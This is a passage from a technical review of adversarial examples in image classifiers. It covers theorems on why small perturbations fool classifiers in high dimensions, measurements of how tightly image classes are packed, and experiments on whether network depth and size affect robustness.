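For comparison, two random points on a high-dimensional sphere are about 1.4 apart in a straight line.

The red set can have any shape, even scattered patches, as long as it covers half the sphere. By the isoperimetric inequality, of all sets that cover half the sphere, a half sphere has the least area within a given distance of it. So if a classifier labels half the sphere "dog", almost every point that it labels "cat" has a "dog" point within 0.1. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) states the matching result for normally distributed data. There, among sets of equal probability, those on one side of a flat boundary have the least probability within a given distance of them.

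A result similar to the one for the sphere holds for the cube of images with pixel values from 0 to 1. For any set that fills at least half the cube, the share of the cube more than an L2 distance ε away is at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε). At ε = 2 this is about 3 in 10 million, in any number of dimensions. The typical distance between two random points in an n-dimensional cube is √(n/6), or 11 for MNIST, 23 for CIFAR-10 and 158 for ImageNet, so a distance of 2 becomes smaller relative to the typical distance as n grows.

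### Rare errors close to every point

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, invented a task in which the two classes are concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. A classifier can separate them perfectly by checking whether a point is more than, say, 1.15 from the centre.

"Adversarial Spheres" trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. The paper then attacked it with a version of PGD that returns to the same sphere after every step, so the correct class never changes. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25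 apart.

Their theorem explains how such rare errors can be so close. It has two premises:

- the data are spread evenly over a sphere in n dimensions;
- the classifier gets a share p of the sphere right, and the rest wrong.

If a classifier labels a fraction p of an n-dimensional sphere correctly, the average distance from a random point on the sphere to the nearest error is therefore at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For a classifier that gets 1% of a 500-dimensional sphere wrong, the limit is 2.33/22.4 = 0.10. Doubling that distance would require an error rate below 2 in a million. Gilmer and colleagues trained networks of three designs on datasets of different sizes, and the distances they measured were all close to the limit.

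The conclusion depends on the classifier making some errors. With unlimited training data, a network with squared activations, which suit this task, learned a perfect classifier with no adversarial examples. With only a million training points, it made no errors on 20 million test points, but its boundary was in the wrong place along most of the 500 axes. A random point has a small component along every axis, so these boundary errors average out, but an attacker can move a point along the worst axes. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) also constructs a nearly perfect robust classifier for the two spheres, so high dimension alone does not rule one out.

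Gilmer and colleagues found that the limit does not apply to MNIST. They constructed a hypothetical error region that contained 1% of the digits, yet the average L2 distance from a digit to the region was 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. Handwritten digits vary much more in some directions than in others, so a classifier could in principle confine its errors to the far end of a direction with high variation. This is not possible on a sphere, where all directions are alike.

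Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument from spheres to any concentrated distribution, meaning one where almost all the probability lies close to every set that holds half of it. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of such data wrong. If half the data lay far from the errors, more than 99% of the data would lie close to that half, leaving less than 1% for the errors, which is a contradiction. So at least half the data must lie fairly close to an error. Because the distribution is concentrated, almost all the data lies close to this half, and therefore close to an error.

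Many standard distributions are concentrated in this sense. For instance, if the n values of an input are independent, an attacker needs to change only on the order of √n of them. But neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent, and Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether real images are concentrated. Their result uses the error-region definition, so it does not apply to a perfect classifier.

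### Two theorems that include perfect classifiers

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, used the prediction-change definition instead, under which the classifier need not make any errors. They made these assumptions:

- a generator g turns a list of d independent, normally distributed numbers z into each image g(z);
- the generator is smooth, so that moving z by a distance t moves the image by at most L × t;
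- the classifier assigns no more than half the images to any one class.

Under these assumptions, the share of images whose label changes within a distance η is at least 1 − √(π/2) × exp(−η²/(2L²)). For η = 2L, this is at least 1 − 1.25 × 0.135 = 83%. The size of such a change relative to the image depends on d, the number of independent quantities behind the image, and not on the number of pixels. If L = 1 and the images have about the same L2 norm as the lists z, that norm is typically about √d. A change of 2L is then about a fifth of the norm for d = 100 and about a fiftieth for d = 10,000.

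In this theorem, the altered image must be one that the generator can produce. Attackers normally don't face this restriction, but removing it makes little difference to the robustness a classifier can achieve. Fawzi and colleagues show how to modify any classifier so that the distance from an image to the nearest unrestricted adversarial example is at least half the distance to the nearest one the generator can produce.

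The theorem covers every way of dividing the images into classes, including the correct one. If a smooth generator with many independent inputs described photographs, most photographs of cats would be a short distance from photographs that people call something else. Fawzi and colleagues accept this consequence and also conclude that if human vision is robust to small perturbations, no smooth, high-dimensional generator can describe natural images.

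Shafahi and colleagues work directly with pixels and do without a generator. Their premises are that

- each class has a probability density over the cube of possible images, which is never more than U times that of uniform random noise;
- the classifier assigns at most half the cube to the class in question.

A random image of that class is then either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of ε, with probability at least

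1 − U × exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

The printed theorem has −2πε² in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected this from the proof.

The images that the classifier assigns to other classes fill at least half the cube. The result for the cube then implies that the points more than ε away from all of these images have a total volume of at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε). If a class has density at most U, the fraction of its images in this region is at most U times that volume, and only those images are safe from perturbations of size at most ε.

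For uniform noise, U is 1, and at ε = 1 the bound gives 99.3%. The bound is much weaker under an L-infinity budget, where the same formula applies with ε as the largest change to any pixel value. At 8/255, even with U = 1, it is about −4, which guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues show that no proof could give a much better bound for the cube, because some sets expand that slowly under L-infinity.

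The bound's usefulness depends on U. Suppose every pixel value in a class of 32 by 32 colour images stays within half of its range. The class then fits into a region with 1/2³⁰⁷² of the cube's volume, so U is at least 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵. The bound would give a positive probability only once ε reached about 26, which is more than the typical distance between two random points in the cube.

Shafahi and colleagues themselves note that enlarging digits by copying pixels raises U just fast enough to cancel the effect of the higher dimension. They suggest that photographs are more vulnerable than digits because photographs are more spread out, which lowers U. The theorem makes this explanation plausible, but they did not measure U for either.

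### How tightly image classes are packed

In 2023, Pal, Sulam and Vidal showed that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class in the data is localised. As Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues explain it, a class is localised if nearly all its probability fits into a region whose volume is at most C × exp(−an), where n is the number of dimensions and C and a are constants. The region must therefore shrink exponentially as n grows, at a rate that depends on the size of the perturbation. Localisation alone is not enough, because two localised classes could still be next to each other, but a stronger version of the condition, which also requires the classes to be well separated, guarantees that a robust classifier exists.

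Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested for localisation in June 2026, using the datasets from their resolution experiments. For each class, they found the principal components, the directions along which its images vary most, next most and so on. They drew the smallest box around all the class's images with its sides along those directions. They report the rate λ = −ln(volume)/n, which stays constant if the box's volume shrinks exponentially as n grows and rises if it shrinks faster.

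| Dataset, average over classes | 32 by 32 | 48 by 48 | 64 by 64 | 96 by 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

A λ of 0.80 means that the typical side of the box is e⁻⁰·⁸ = 0.45 long, compared with 1 for the cube. At a λ of 2.91, it is 0.05 long.

These numbers make the bound of Shafahi and colleagues useless. If a class fits into a box of volume V, its density must reach at least 1/V somewhere, so U is at least exp(λn). Writing the perturbation as a mean squared error γ, with ε² = nγ, turns the bound into

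1 − exp(n(λ − πγ)) / (2π√(nγ)).

For VegSeed at 32 by 32, n is 3,072 and λ is 0.80. An error γ of 0.0001 corresponds to a typical change of 0.01 per pixel value. The exponent is then 3,072 × (0.80 − 0.0003) = 2,457, and the lower bound on the probability of adversarial examples is minus 10¹⁰⁶⁶, which guarantees nothing. For the bound to be positive, γ would have to be about 0.25, a typical change of 0.5 per pixel value, which is enough to turn any image plain grey.

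The estimates of λ are rough. A class needs more images than dimensions for the box to have any volume, but a 96-by-96 color image has 27,648 dimensions and each VegSeed class has only 300 photographs. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore made 100 versions of each photograph by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing it. They made 60 versions for Food-30 and 36 for ResynthDB. They describe this as a numerical device, not an attempt to sample the real class.

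A hundred versions of one photograph are much more alike than a hundred different photographs, so the box probably misses much of the variety in the class and comes out too small. The problem gets worse at higher resolution, because VegSeed has about ten images per dimension at 32 by 32 but only 1.09 at 96 by 96. With so few images, some sides of the box will be too short by chance, which may explain part of the rise in λ. The shape of the box causes the opposite error, since its corners are likely to be empty and the class may fill only a tiny part of it.

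The claim that volumes shrink faster than exponentially is therefore doubtful, but the case against the bound hardly depends on that claim. With γ at 0.0001 and n at 3,072, the bound is vacuous for any λ above about 0.0007, so it would still be vacuous if the estimate of 0.80 were a thousand times too high.

A vacuous bound does not show that robust classifiers exist. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues say that checking whether real image classes are also separated well enough is generally intractable. Results for particular classifiers are better evidence. On MNIST, verification has guaranteed at least 93.32% robust accuracy for one network under an L-infinity budget of 0.3, so adversarial examples of that size are avoidable for most digits.

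Human vision is the best evidence that adversarial examples are avoidable for photographs. People sort the same pictures into the same classes as networks do, and the perturbations that fool networks seldom change people's answers. If the geometry of photographs made small adversarial perturbations unavoidable for every classifier, people would be vulnerable to them too. This evidence is weaker than a proof because those perturbations target networks, and nobody can compute input gradients for human vision to attack it in the same way.

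*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* concludes that the question in its title is ill-posed, since the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, treats the result for spheres as a warning about geometry, not as proof that robustness on real images is impossible. These theorems therefore don't explain why the change per pixel falls at higher resolutions, and the networks may be part of the cause.

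### The regions that networks assign to a class

Some proofs concern networks instead of data. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) shows that various convolutional networks with random weights, of any fixed depth and any width, have adversarial examples. The proof uses the same kind of inequality as the theorems about data, but it applies to untrained networks.

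In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues proposed an explanation for adversarial examples in trained networks. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class such as "cat" as the set of all possible images that the network scores above 0.9 for that class, including images that look nothing like a cat. They argue that if this set extends in almost every direction of the image space, every other image must be close to it.

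To sample the set, they start from random noise, with each pixel value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They follow the gradient that raises the score for "cat", clip the pixel values to the valid range after each step, and stop when the score passes 0.9. They then estimate the dimension of the resulting collection of images in two ways.

The participation ratio of a set of images is the squared sum of their variances along the principal components, divided by the sum of the squared variances. Four directions with variances 1, 1, 1 and 0 give 9/3 = 3. Variances of 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1.69/1.03 ≈ 1.6, because one direction dominates.

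The two-nearest-neighbour method estimates dimension by comparing each image's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours in the sample. In a space of many dimensions, the two distances are almost equal. In d dimensions, a fraction 1.1⁻ᵈ of images have a second neighbour more than 1.1 times as far away as the first. That is 83% of images in two dimensions, 15% in 20 and practically none in 500. With too few samples, the method underestimates high dimensions, so the figures for networks are lower limits.

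| Set of images | Input dimension | Participation ratio | Two nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard WideResNet-28-10, one CIFAR-10 class | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks, one class | 3,072 | about 250 | at least 150 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, one class | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Standard ResNet-50, one ImageNet class | 150,528 | over 130,000 | – |
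| ImageNet photographs, one class | 150,528 | about 20 | – |

CLIP, which matches images to captions, gave similar results. Some images matched "a photo of a bedroom" far better than real photographs do. These images had a participation ratio above 135,000, and so did images that matched a string of random letters. All of them looked like noise.

Salvatore and colleagues use a simple model to connect dimension with distance. They replace the network's region with a d-dimensional ellipsoid, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

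(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root-mean-square length of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. The first term is the distance in the directions that the ellipsoid does not extend in at all. For D = 3,072, it falls from 509 when d is 20 to 2 when d is 3,060. The second term is the remaining distance in the directions where the ellipsoid does extend but not far enough. With semi-axes between 6 and 30, they put the total at about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids and about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

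A squared distance of 50 is an L2 distance of about 7, whereas the Carlini-Wagner attack reached a random target on CIFAR-10 with an L2 distance of only 0.33. The model therefore explains why a region would be closer in a higher dimension, but not why real perturbations are so small.

### What the 18 networks leave open

Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. Networks with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower-dimensional regions, and the random noise had to move further to reach them. The same pattern appeared in a smaller test on ImageNet, which used nine classes and only the participation ratio. In the most robust networks, a few of the lowest-dimensional classes produced recognisable pictures. For example, a network with 71.07% robust accuracy turned noise into horses, dogs and deer, classes whose participation ratios were between 80 and 140.

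The comparison leaves out networks with gradient masking, which would have made sampling much slower. The sampling also failed for one class in each of two networks, one of them the record holder on CIFAR-10.

Part of the correlation may come from the way the images were sampled. The starting point, uniform noise, has a participation ratio of 3,072. If a tiny change is enough to make a network classify noise as a cat, the final image is still almost entirely noise, and the estimated dimension stays close to 3,072. If the noise has to change a lot, it picks up structure and the estimate falls. The dimension and the distance would then both reflect how easily the network's output can be pushed towards a class, which is close to what robust accuracy measures. The results for standard networks fit this account, since the noise changed very little and the variances of the final images cluster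 around 0.1, near the 0.083 of uniform noise.

A network's scores change continuously with the pixels, so an image with a score of 0.95 stays above 0.9 after a small enough change in any direction. The region of images scoring above 0.9 therefore has all 3,072 dimensions in every network, robust or not. The set of images that people would call cats also has all 3,072, since a photograph of a cat with faint noise still shows a cat. The participation ratio instead measures how evenly a particular sample spreads over the directions. Comparing a sample grown from noise with a set of clean photographs exaggerates the difference between networks and people.

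One of the 18 networks fits the hypothesis poorly. It has 43.21% robust accuracy, but the participation ratios of its classes range from 1,397 to 3,016, and its samples are unrecognisable. Its highest ratio, for frogs, is nearly as high as for a standard network with no robust accuracy. A network can evidently gain considerable robustness before the dimension falls much.

Even a perfect correlation would not show that lower-dimensional regions make a network robust. Adversarial training pushes decision boundaries away from the training images, and the lower dimension could be a result of that. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to change the dimension. A direct test would lower the dimension without showing the network any attacked images, then measure whether its robust accuracy rises.

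## Whether deeper networks are easier to fool

Networks vary widely in depth. VGG-19 has 19 layers, and the WideResNet with the best known robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has 94. The worry that depth itself makes a network fragile dates from the first paper on adversarial examples in deep networks. If every layer can enlarge a perturbation a little, these effects multiply, and many layers together can enlarge it enormously.

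### Multiplying the layers

For each layer φₖ, Szegedy and colleagues looked for a constant Lₖ such that

‖φₖ(x + r) − φₖ(x)‖ ≤ Lₖ × ‖r‖

for every input x and every change r. The smallest such constant is the layer's Lipschitz constant, the most by which the layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. A network of K layers can then stretch a difference by at most L₁ × L₂ × … × L_K. With a factor of 1.5 per layer, this product is 58 after 10 layers and 3,325 after 20.

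The factor of a fully connected layer is at most the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. A convolution is also a matrix multiplication, and Szegedy and colleagues derived the corresponding bound from the Fourier transforms of the filters. ReLU and max pooling never increase the difference between two inputs. For AlexNet's eight layers, the bounds are 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4, and their product is about 793,000.

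A small product of the layers' Lipschitz bounds would guarantee robustness. If the correct class's logit leads by m, no perturbation with an L2 size below m / (√2 × product) can change the classification. (The √2 allows for one logit falling while another rises.) With a lead of 10 and pixel values from 0 to 1, the guarantee for AlexNet covers perturbations up to about 0.000009. The perturbations that fooled AlexNet in 2013 had an average L2 size of about 2.5. That attack did not find the smallest perturbations that would work, but even one a hundred times smaller would be over 2,000 times the guaranteed size. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that a large bound does not imply that adversarial examples exist.

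The product overestimates so much because successive layers seldom stretch the same direction. For example, one layer might multiply the first of two numbers by 3 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer might multiply the first by 0.1 and the second by 3. The largest factor in each layer is 3, so the bound is 9, but together the layers multiply both numbers by 0.3.

ReLUs make the layer-by-layer bound overstate the true factor even more. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) gives the example of the absolute value |x|, which a network can compute as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The layer-by-layer bound is 2 because it allows for both units moving the output at once, but only one is ever on at a time, so the true factor is 1. No network can compute |x| with a layer-by-layer bound below 2, and the mismatch gets worse for functions with more bends.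 This is a weakness in a defence that Szegedy and colleagues had suggested, which penalises each layer's factor during training, because the penalty can steer a network away from functions whose true factor is small.

A network may also be much less steep near a particular image than at its steepest point. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) therefore gives a guarantee that depends only on the slope within a fixed radius of the image.

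Random weights show how far the bound can drift from typical behaviour. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, proved that the expected stretching factor of a network with random weights is at most the product, over its layers, of

(√h_in + √h_out) × σ,

where h_in and h_out are the widths before and after the layer and σ is the standard deviation of its weights. They conclude that wider and deeper networks have larger bounds. For width, this holds only if σ stays fixed. With the usual variance of 2/h and layers of equal width h, each factor is 2√h × √(2/h) = 2.83, whatever the width.

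The bound still compounds with depth, reaching about 33,000 after 10 layers and a billion after 20. But for a network with exactly these weights, the theorem behind the square-root law implies that the typical input gradient does not depend on the number of layers. The results differ because the bound assumes that every layer stretches the perturbation as much as it can. An ordinary perturbation leaves each layer in a direction that the next layer stretches about as much as any other, and on average the ReLUs that are off cancel the growth. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained networks behave more like the bound or the average.

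### Networks with standard training

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) took nearly the opposite view of depth in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, arguing that a classifier is fragile when it is too simple for its task.

Their example uses images as small as 2 by 2 pixels. Images in one class have a bright column and 0.05 added to every pixel, while images in the other have a bright row and 0.05 subtracted from every pixel. A linear classifier can't detect the line's orientation, but it can separate the classes perfectly by total brightness, which is 2.2 for columns and 1.8 for rows. An attacker then has to shift each pixel by only 0.05, an L2 change of 0.1. A quadratic classifier can multiply the difference between the top-left and bottom-right pixels by the difference between the bottom-left and top-right pixels, which gives 1 for a column and −1 for a row.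 To change the sign, an attacker has to make two diagonally opposite pixels equal. This takes an L2 change of 0.71, about seven times the change needed to fool the linear classifier, even though both classifiers are 100% accurate.

Results on real images only partly supported the argument. Fawzi and colleagues trained support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, to tell handwritten 4s from 5s, with every image scaled to length 1. The average perturbation needed to fool the classifier was 0.08 for a linear machine, 0.19 for a quadratic one and 0.24 for a cubic one. For airplanes and cars from CIFAR-10, the figures were 0.04, 0.03 and 0.04, so the more flexible classifiers were no harder to fool on that task.

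They then compared CIFAR-10 networks with one, two and three convolutional layers, where each layer had 50 channels and was followed by pooling. They stopped training early where necessary so that all three networks had an error rate of about 35%. DeepFool needed clearly larger perturbations for two layers than for one, but only slightly larger ones for three than for two. Changing the number of channels in a one-layer network made almost no difference to the perturbation size. On ImageNet, fooling either VGG-16 or VGG-19 took a perturbation with an L2 norm about 0.3% of the image's.

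This comparison is fairer than most because the networks had matched error rates. But each extra layer also added pooling, so the deeper networks combined information from larger patches of the image. Some of the networks would also have benefited from more training. The experiment shows that adding layers does not necessarily make a network easier to fool, though it tested only relatively shallow networks.

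*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 networks trained on ImageNet and found that the perturbation needed to fool them fell in proportion to the logarithm of the error rate, so each halving of the error rate reduced robustness by about the same amount. Architecture affected robustness more than network size did. *On the uncertainty principle of neural networks* (2022), which reviews these results, notes that networks in the same family, such as the VGGs or the ResNets, were about equally robust. Most adversarial examples also transferred only within a family, though some VGG networks were an exception.

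Among networks of similar design, fooling the deeper ones took a slightly larger L-infinity change. Deeper networks in a family are usually more accurate, and more accurate networks were less robust overall, so even this small increase is stronger evidence than its size suggests that depth helps robustness.

The clearest evidence on the other side comes from Kent (2022), in *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness*. He treats a network as a system in which two nearby starting points drift apart layer by layer. He measures its susceptibility ratio, which is the change an attack causes in the network's output divided by the change it makes to the input, with both changes taken as root-mean-square averages per value. His attack takes five gradient steps to move the output as far as possible, whether or not the label changes.

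Kent trained five ResNets on Food-101, a dataset of photographs of 101 dishes. Their ratios were 781 for ResNet-18, 791 for ResNet-34, 854 for ResNet-50, 893 for ResNet-101 and 847 for ResNet-152. If each layer of ResNet-152 had multiplied the perturbation as much as the average layer of ResNet-18 did, its ratio would have been about 10²⁴.

He also built plain networks, stacks of convolution, batch normalisation and ReLU. The table gives their ratios with 32 channels per layer.

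| Layers | Untrained, random inputs | Trained, photographs of dishes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 579 |
| 4 | 1.02 | 1,470 |
| 8 | 2.79 | 2,144 |
| 16 | 15.5 | 2,361 |
| 32 | 109 | 3,163 |
| 64 | 96 | 2,046 |

In the untrained networks, the ratio grows roughly exponentially up to 32 layers. Training raises it at every depth but flattens the curve. The ratio falls at 64 layers in both trained and untrained networks, and Kent does not explain why. Width again had little effect. The trained 32-layer networks had ratios between 2,988 and 3,257 with 32 to 256 channels.

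Kent concludes that adding layers increases a network's vulnerability faster than its accuracy, and his figures support this for plain networks of up to 32 layers. However, the susceptibility ratio does not measure distance to the decision boundary, because scaling up the logits raises the ratio without moving any boundary. Kent did find a strong inverse correlation between the ratio and accuracy under attack (−0.91 at one perturbation size), so the ratio does track vulnerability to some degree in his networks.

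### Where the weights start

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, looked for the reason that theories of depth disagree. Their main theorem covers fully connected ReLU networks under lazy training, in which the weights barely move from their random starting values. It limits the average change in the output, per unit of perturbation size, when the perturbation is random. For L layers of width m, with d inputs and o outputs, the limit is, up to a constant factor,

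( √(L³m/d) × exp(−m/L³) + √(o/d) ) × γ^(L−2).

The number γ depends on the variance of the initial weights. It is 0.71 when the variance is 1/m (LeCun initialisation) and 1 when the variance is 2/m (He initialisation).

With LeCun's weights, each additional layer multiplies the limit by 0.71, so the factor for a ten-layer network is 1/16. Zhu and colleagues conclude that depth helps robustness in this case. But the same weights also shrink the signal from the image, which weakens this conclusion. If the effect of a perturbation and the gap between the class scores both become 16 times smaller, the network is exactly as easy to fool as before. Zhu and colleagues mention this loss of signal, but only as an obstacle to training deep networks that start with these weights.

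With He's weights, γ^(L−2) is 1, so depth enters only through the term with L³. For a ten-layer network on MNIST images, that term is about 13 at a width of 1,000 and about 0.00001 at a width of 16,384, while the other term is 0.11 at both widths. So depth can matter a great deal in a narrow network but hardly at all in a very wide one. This fits the theorem on typical gradients, which also uses He's weights.

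Earlier proofs look much more pessimistic. Zhu and colleagues convert the result of Huang and colleagues to the same measure and get a limit that grows exponentially with depth. A 2021 proof by Wu and co-authors gives a limit that grows as a power of depth. All of these are upper limits, so they can't contradict one another, and the lowest is the most informative.

In experiments with networks of 2 to 10 layers, sensitivity to random perturbations rose with depth under He initialisation and fell under LeCun initialisation, as the theorem predicts. However, ordinary image classifiers fall outside the lazy regime because their weights change considerably during training. Outside that regime, Zhu and colleagues bound the sensitivity only of two-layer networks, so those results can't show the effect of depth. Wider two-layer networks were more robust.

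### Depth and size in adversarial training

A network in adversarial training has to give the same label to every image in a box around each photograph. This takes a more intricate decision boundary than separating the photographs themselves, which is a good reason to expect larger networks to do better. Mądry and colleagues found that a network with too little capacity, meaning too few weights to represent such a boundary, loses much of its robustness. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) agree in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* that larger networks are more robust, and cite the same finding by Xie and Yuille, whose ImageNet networks included a 638-layer ResNet.

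Increasing network size alone raised robust accuracy by only about two points. Gowal and colleagues trained WideResNet-28-10 ten times on CIFAR-10, and its robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255 averaged 50.80%, with a spread of 0.23 points. WideResNet-34-20, which is deeper and wider and has 186 million weights instead of 36 million, reached 52.91%. Training the smaller network with additional images from outside CIFAR-10 raised its robust accuracy to 58.41%.

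Huang and colleagues asked where in the network the extra layers should go. WideResNet-34-10 has three stages, each with five blocks of two convolutional layers, plus four other layers. They tried 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 blocks in each stage, trained all 125 resulting networks on attacked CIFAR-10 images, and ranked them by accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

Networks with over 80 million weights were less robust than some with 20 million. Among networks of about 20 million weights, accuracy under attack varied by about 6 points. The five most robust networks all had one or three blocks in the last stage, and the best had nine blocks in the first stage, seven in the second and one in the last. The standard layout, with five blocks in each stage, ranked 45th. When Huang and colleagues changed one stage at a time, removing blocks from either of the first two stages lowered robustness, while removing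 them from the last stage raised it.

The winning network is deeper than the standard one, although it has about half the weights. Its 17 blocks of two layers, plus four other layers, make 38 layers, four more than the standard network has. It has fewer weights because it has less capacity in the last stage, where the layers are widest. The experiment is therefore evidence against putting capacity in the last stage, but not against depth.

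Reducing width had a similar effect. Cutting the last stage's width multiplier from 10 to 4 gave about 54% accuracy under attack, matching the best depth setting, with 17 million weights instead of 22 million. Cutting it further to 2 lowered robustness. Huang and colleagues report that the same rule improved VGG networks, DenseNets and networks designed by automated search.

Other results on width and depth are mixed. Huang and colleagues cite gains of 3 to 5 points from replacing ResNets with WideResNets, but they also cite Wu and co-authors, who found that greater width can make a network's output less stable under perturbation. Kent reports that another team, Huang, Lu and co-authors, found in 2022 that deeper residual networks were more robust than wider ones, and he acknowledges that this conflicts with his own results.

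The newest comparison, from March 2026, is about size and layout more than depth. In *NERO-Net*, Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026) used an evolutionary algorithm to design CIFAR-10 networks that would resist attack without adversarial training. They argue that studies of adversarially trained networks can't separate the effect of the design from the effect of the training. Afterwards they gave the same adversarial training to their best network, which has 26.7 million weights, and to an older evolved network, which has 3.4 million.

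Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the larger network classified 34% of all test images correctly and the smaller one about 40%. Under a shortened version of AutoAttack with an L2 budget of 0.5, the larger network did better, with about 60% against 52% for the smaller. Valentim and colleagues suspect that the training settings suited the smaller network better, which is plausible but untested. If they are right, training large and small networks in the same way isn't enough to make the comparison fair.

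### Why the experiments disagree

The next table sets the main experiments side by side.

| Study | Networks and range of depth or size | Training | Attack | Result with more depth or size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fawzi and colleagues | Plain, 1 to 3 layers | Standard, equal error rates | DeepFool | More robust, mostly from 1 to 2 layers |
| *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* | 18 ImageNet networks | Standard | Several | Slightly more robust in L-infinity with depth |
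| Kent | ResNets, 18 to 152 layers | Standard | Five steps, largest change in output | Output 8% more sensitive |
| Kent | Plain, 2 to 64 layers | Standard | Five steps, largest change in output | 5.5 times as sensitive at 32 layers, 3.5 times at 64 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Fully connected, 2 to 10 layers | Standard | Random perturbations | More or less sensitive, depending on initial weights |
| Gowal and colleagues | WideResNets, 36 and 186 million weights | Adversarial | AutoAttack and another strong attack | 2.1 points more robust |
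| Huang and colleagues | WideResNets, 10 to 58 layers | Adversarial | PGD, 20 steps | Depends on the stage |
| Valentim and colleagues | Two evolved networks, 3.4 and 26.7 million weights | Adversarial | AutoAttack | Less robust in L-infinity, more in L2 |

None of these experiments varies depth alone, and doing so is hardly possible. Adding a layer also adds weights, unless the designer makes the other layers narrower, which changes the width.

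Residual connections probably explain the contrast between Kent's two sets of networks. A residual block adds a correction to its input. If the correction has a stretching factor of s, the whole block has a factor of at most 1 + s. If s is 0.02, fifty blocks stretch a difference by a factor of at most 1.02⁵⁰ = 2.7. For fifty plain layers, each with a factor of 1.5, the bound is over 600 million. The values of s in real ResNets may well be larger, but each correction in a deep residual network can be small, whereas a plain network has to pass the whole signal through every layer. Results for plain networks are therefore weak evidence about the ResNets and WideResNets used in most ImageNet and CIFAR-10 tests.

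Differences in clean accuracy may explain part of the disagreement at small depths. Fawzi and colleagues held the error rate constant and found that a second layer helped. Kent did not hold it constant, and his ratio more than doubled between two layers and four. He attacked only photographs that all his trained networks had classified correctly, so they must have been easy even for the two-layer network. That network may have scored the correct class unusually far above the others on those images, which would make it look more robust than it is on the whole dataset. The two experiments also measured different things. A deeper network can react more strongly to a perturbation and still need a larger one to change its answer, if the gap between its class scores has grown even more.

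For adversarially trained networks, the number of weights is a poor guide to robustness unless we also know where the weights are and how much training data was used. Gowal and colleagues compared standard layouts and found the larger one more robust, while Huang and colleagues compared many unusual layouts and found some small ones more robust than much larger ones. Both findings can be right because the layouts were different. Both groups also trained their networks on only the CIFAR-10 training set in these comparisons, and scaling laws fitted since then imply that a larger network brings its full benefit only when the dataset grows with it.

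The strength of the attack can change measured accuracy by more than the network's design does. Gowal and colleagues trained a WideResNet-70-16 with MART, a variant of adversarial training, and it kept 71.08% accuracy under 20-step PGD but only 60.63% under stronger attacks. Huang and colleagues used ordinary adversarial training, so their ranking of networks may change less under stronger attacks. Still, the 10-point drop in Gowal's network is larger than the 6-point spread among Huang's networks of similar size.

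With standard training, a weak attack can even make two networks appear to differ in robustness when they barely do. Under FGSM at 8/255, the two networks that Valentim and colleagues compared still classified 48% and 40% of images correctly, which made the new design look more robust. Under 20-step PGD with the same budget, the figures were 0.13% and zero.

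## What the perturbations tell us about the features a network uses

An adversarial perturbation might exploit a flaw in one particular network, or it might alter a pattern that helps to tell the classes apart. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that standard attacks often alter useful patterns that people cannot see.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

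Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. The length of an animal's fur could be a feature, and so could a faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels. They scale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the dataset. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, they call a feature

- useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero, so that its sign tends to match the label;
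- robustly useful if that average stays above zero when an attacker lowers y × f(x) as far as the budget allows on every image;
- useful but non-robust if the average is above zero on ordinary images but the attacker can push it below zero.

Suppose the average is 0.3. If the attacker can lower the feature's value by only 0.1, the average stays positive, at 0.2, and the feature is robust. If the attacker can lower it by 0.5, the average becomes −0.2 and the feature points to the wrong class.

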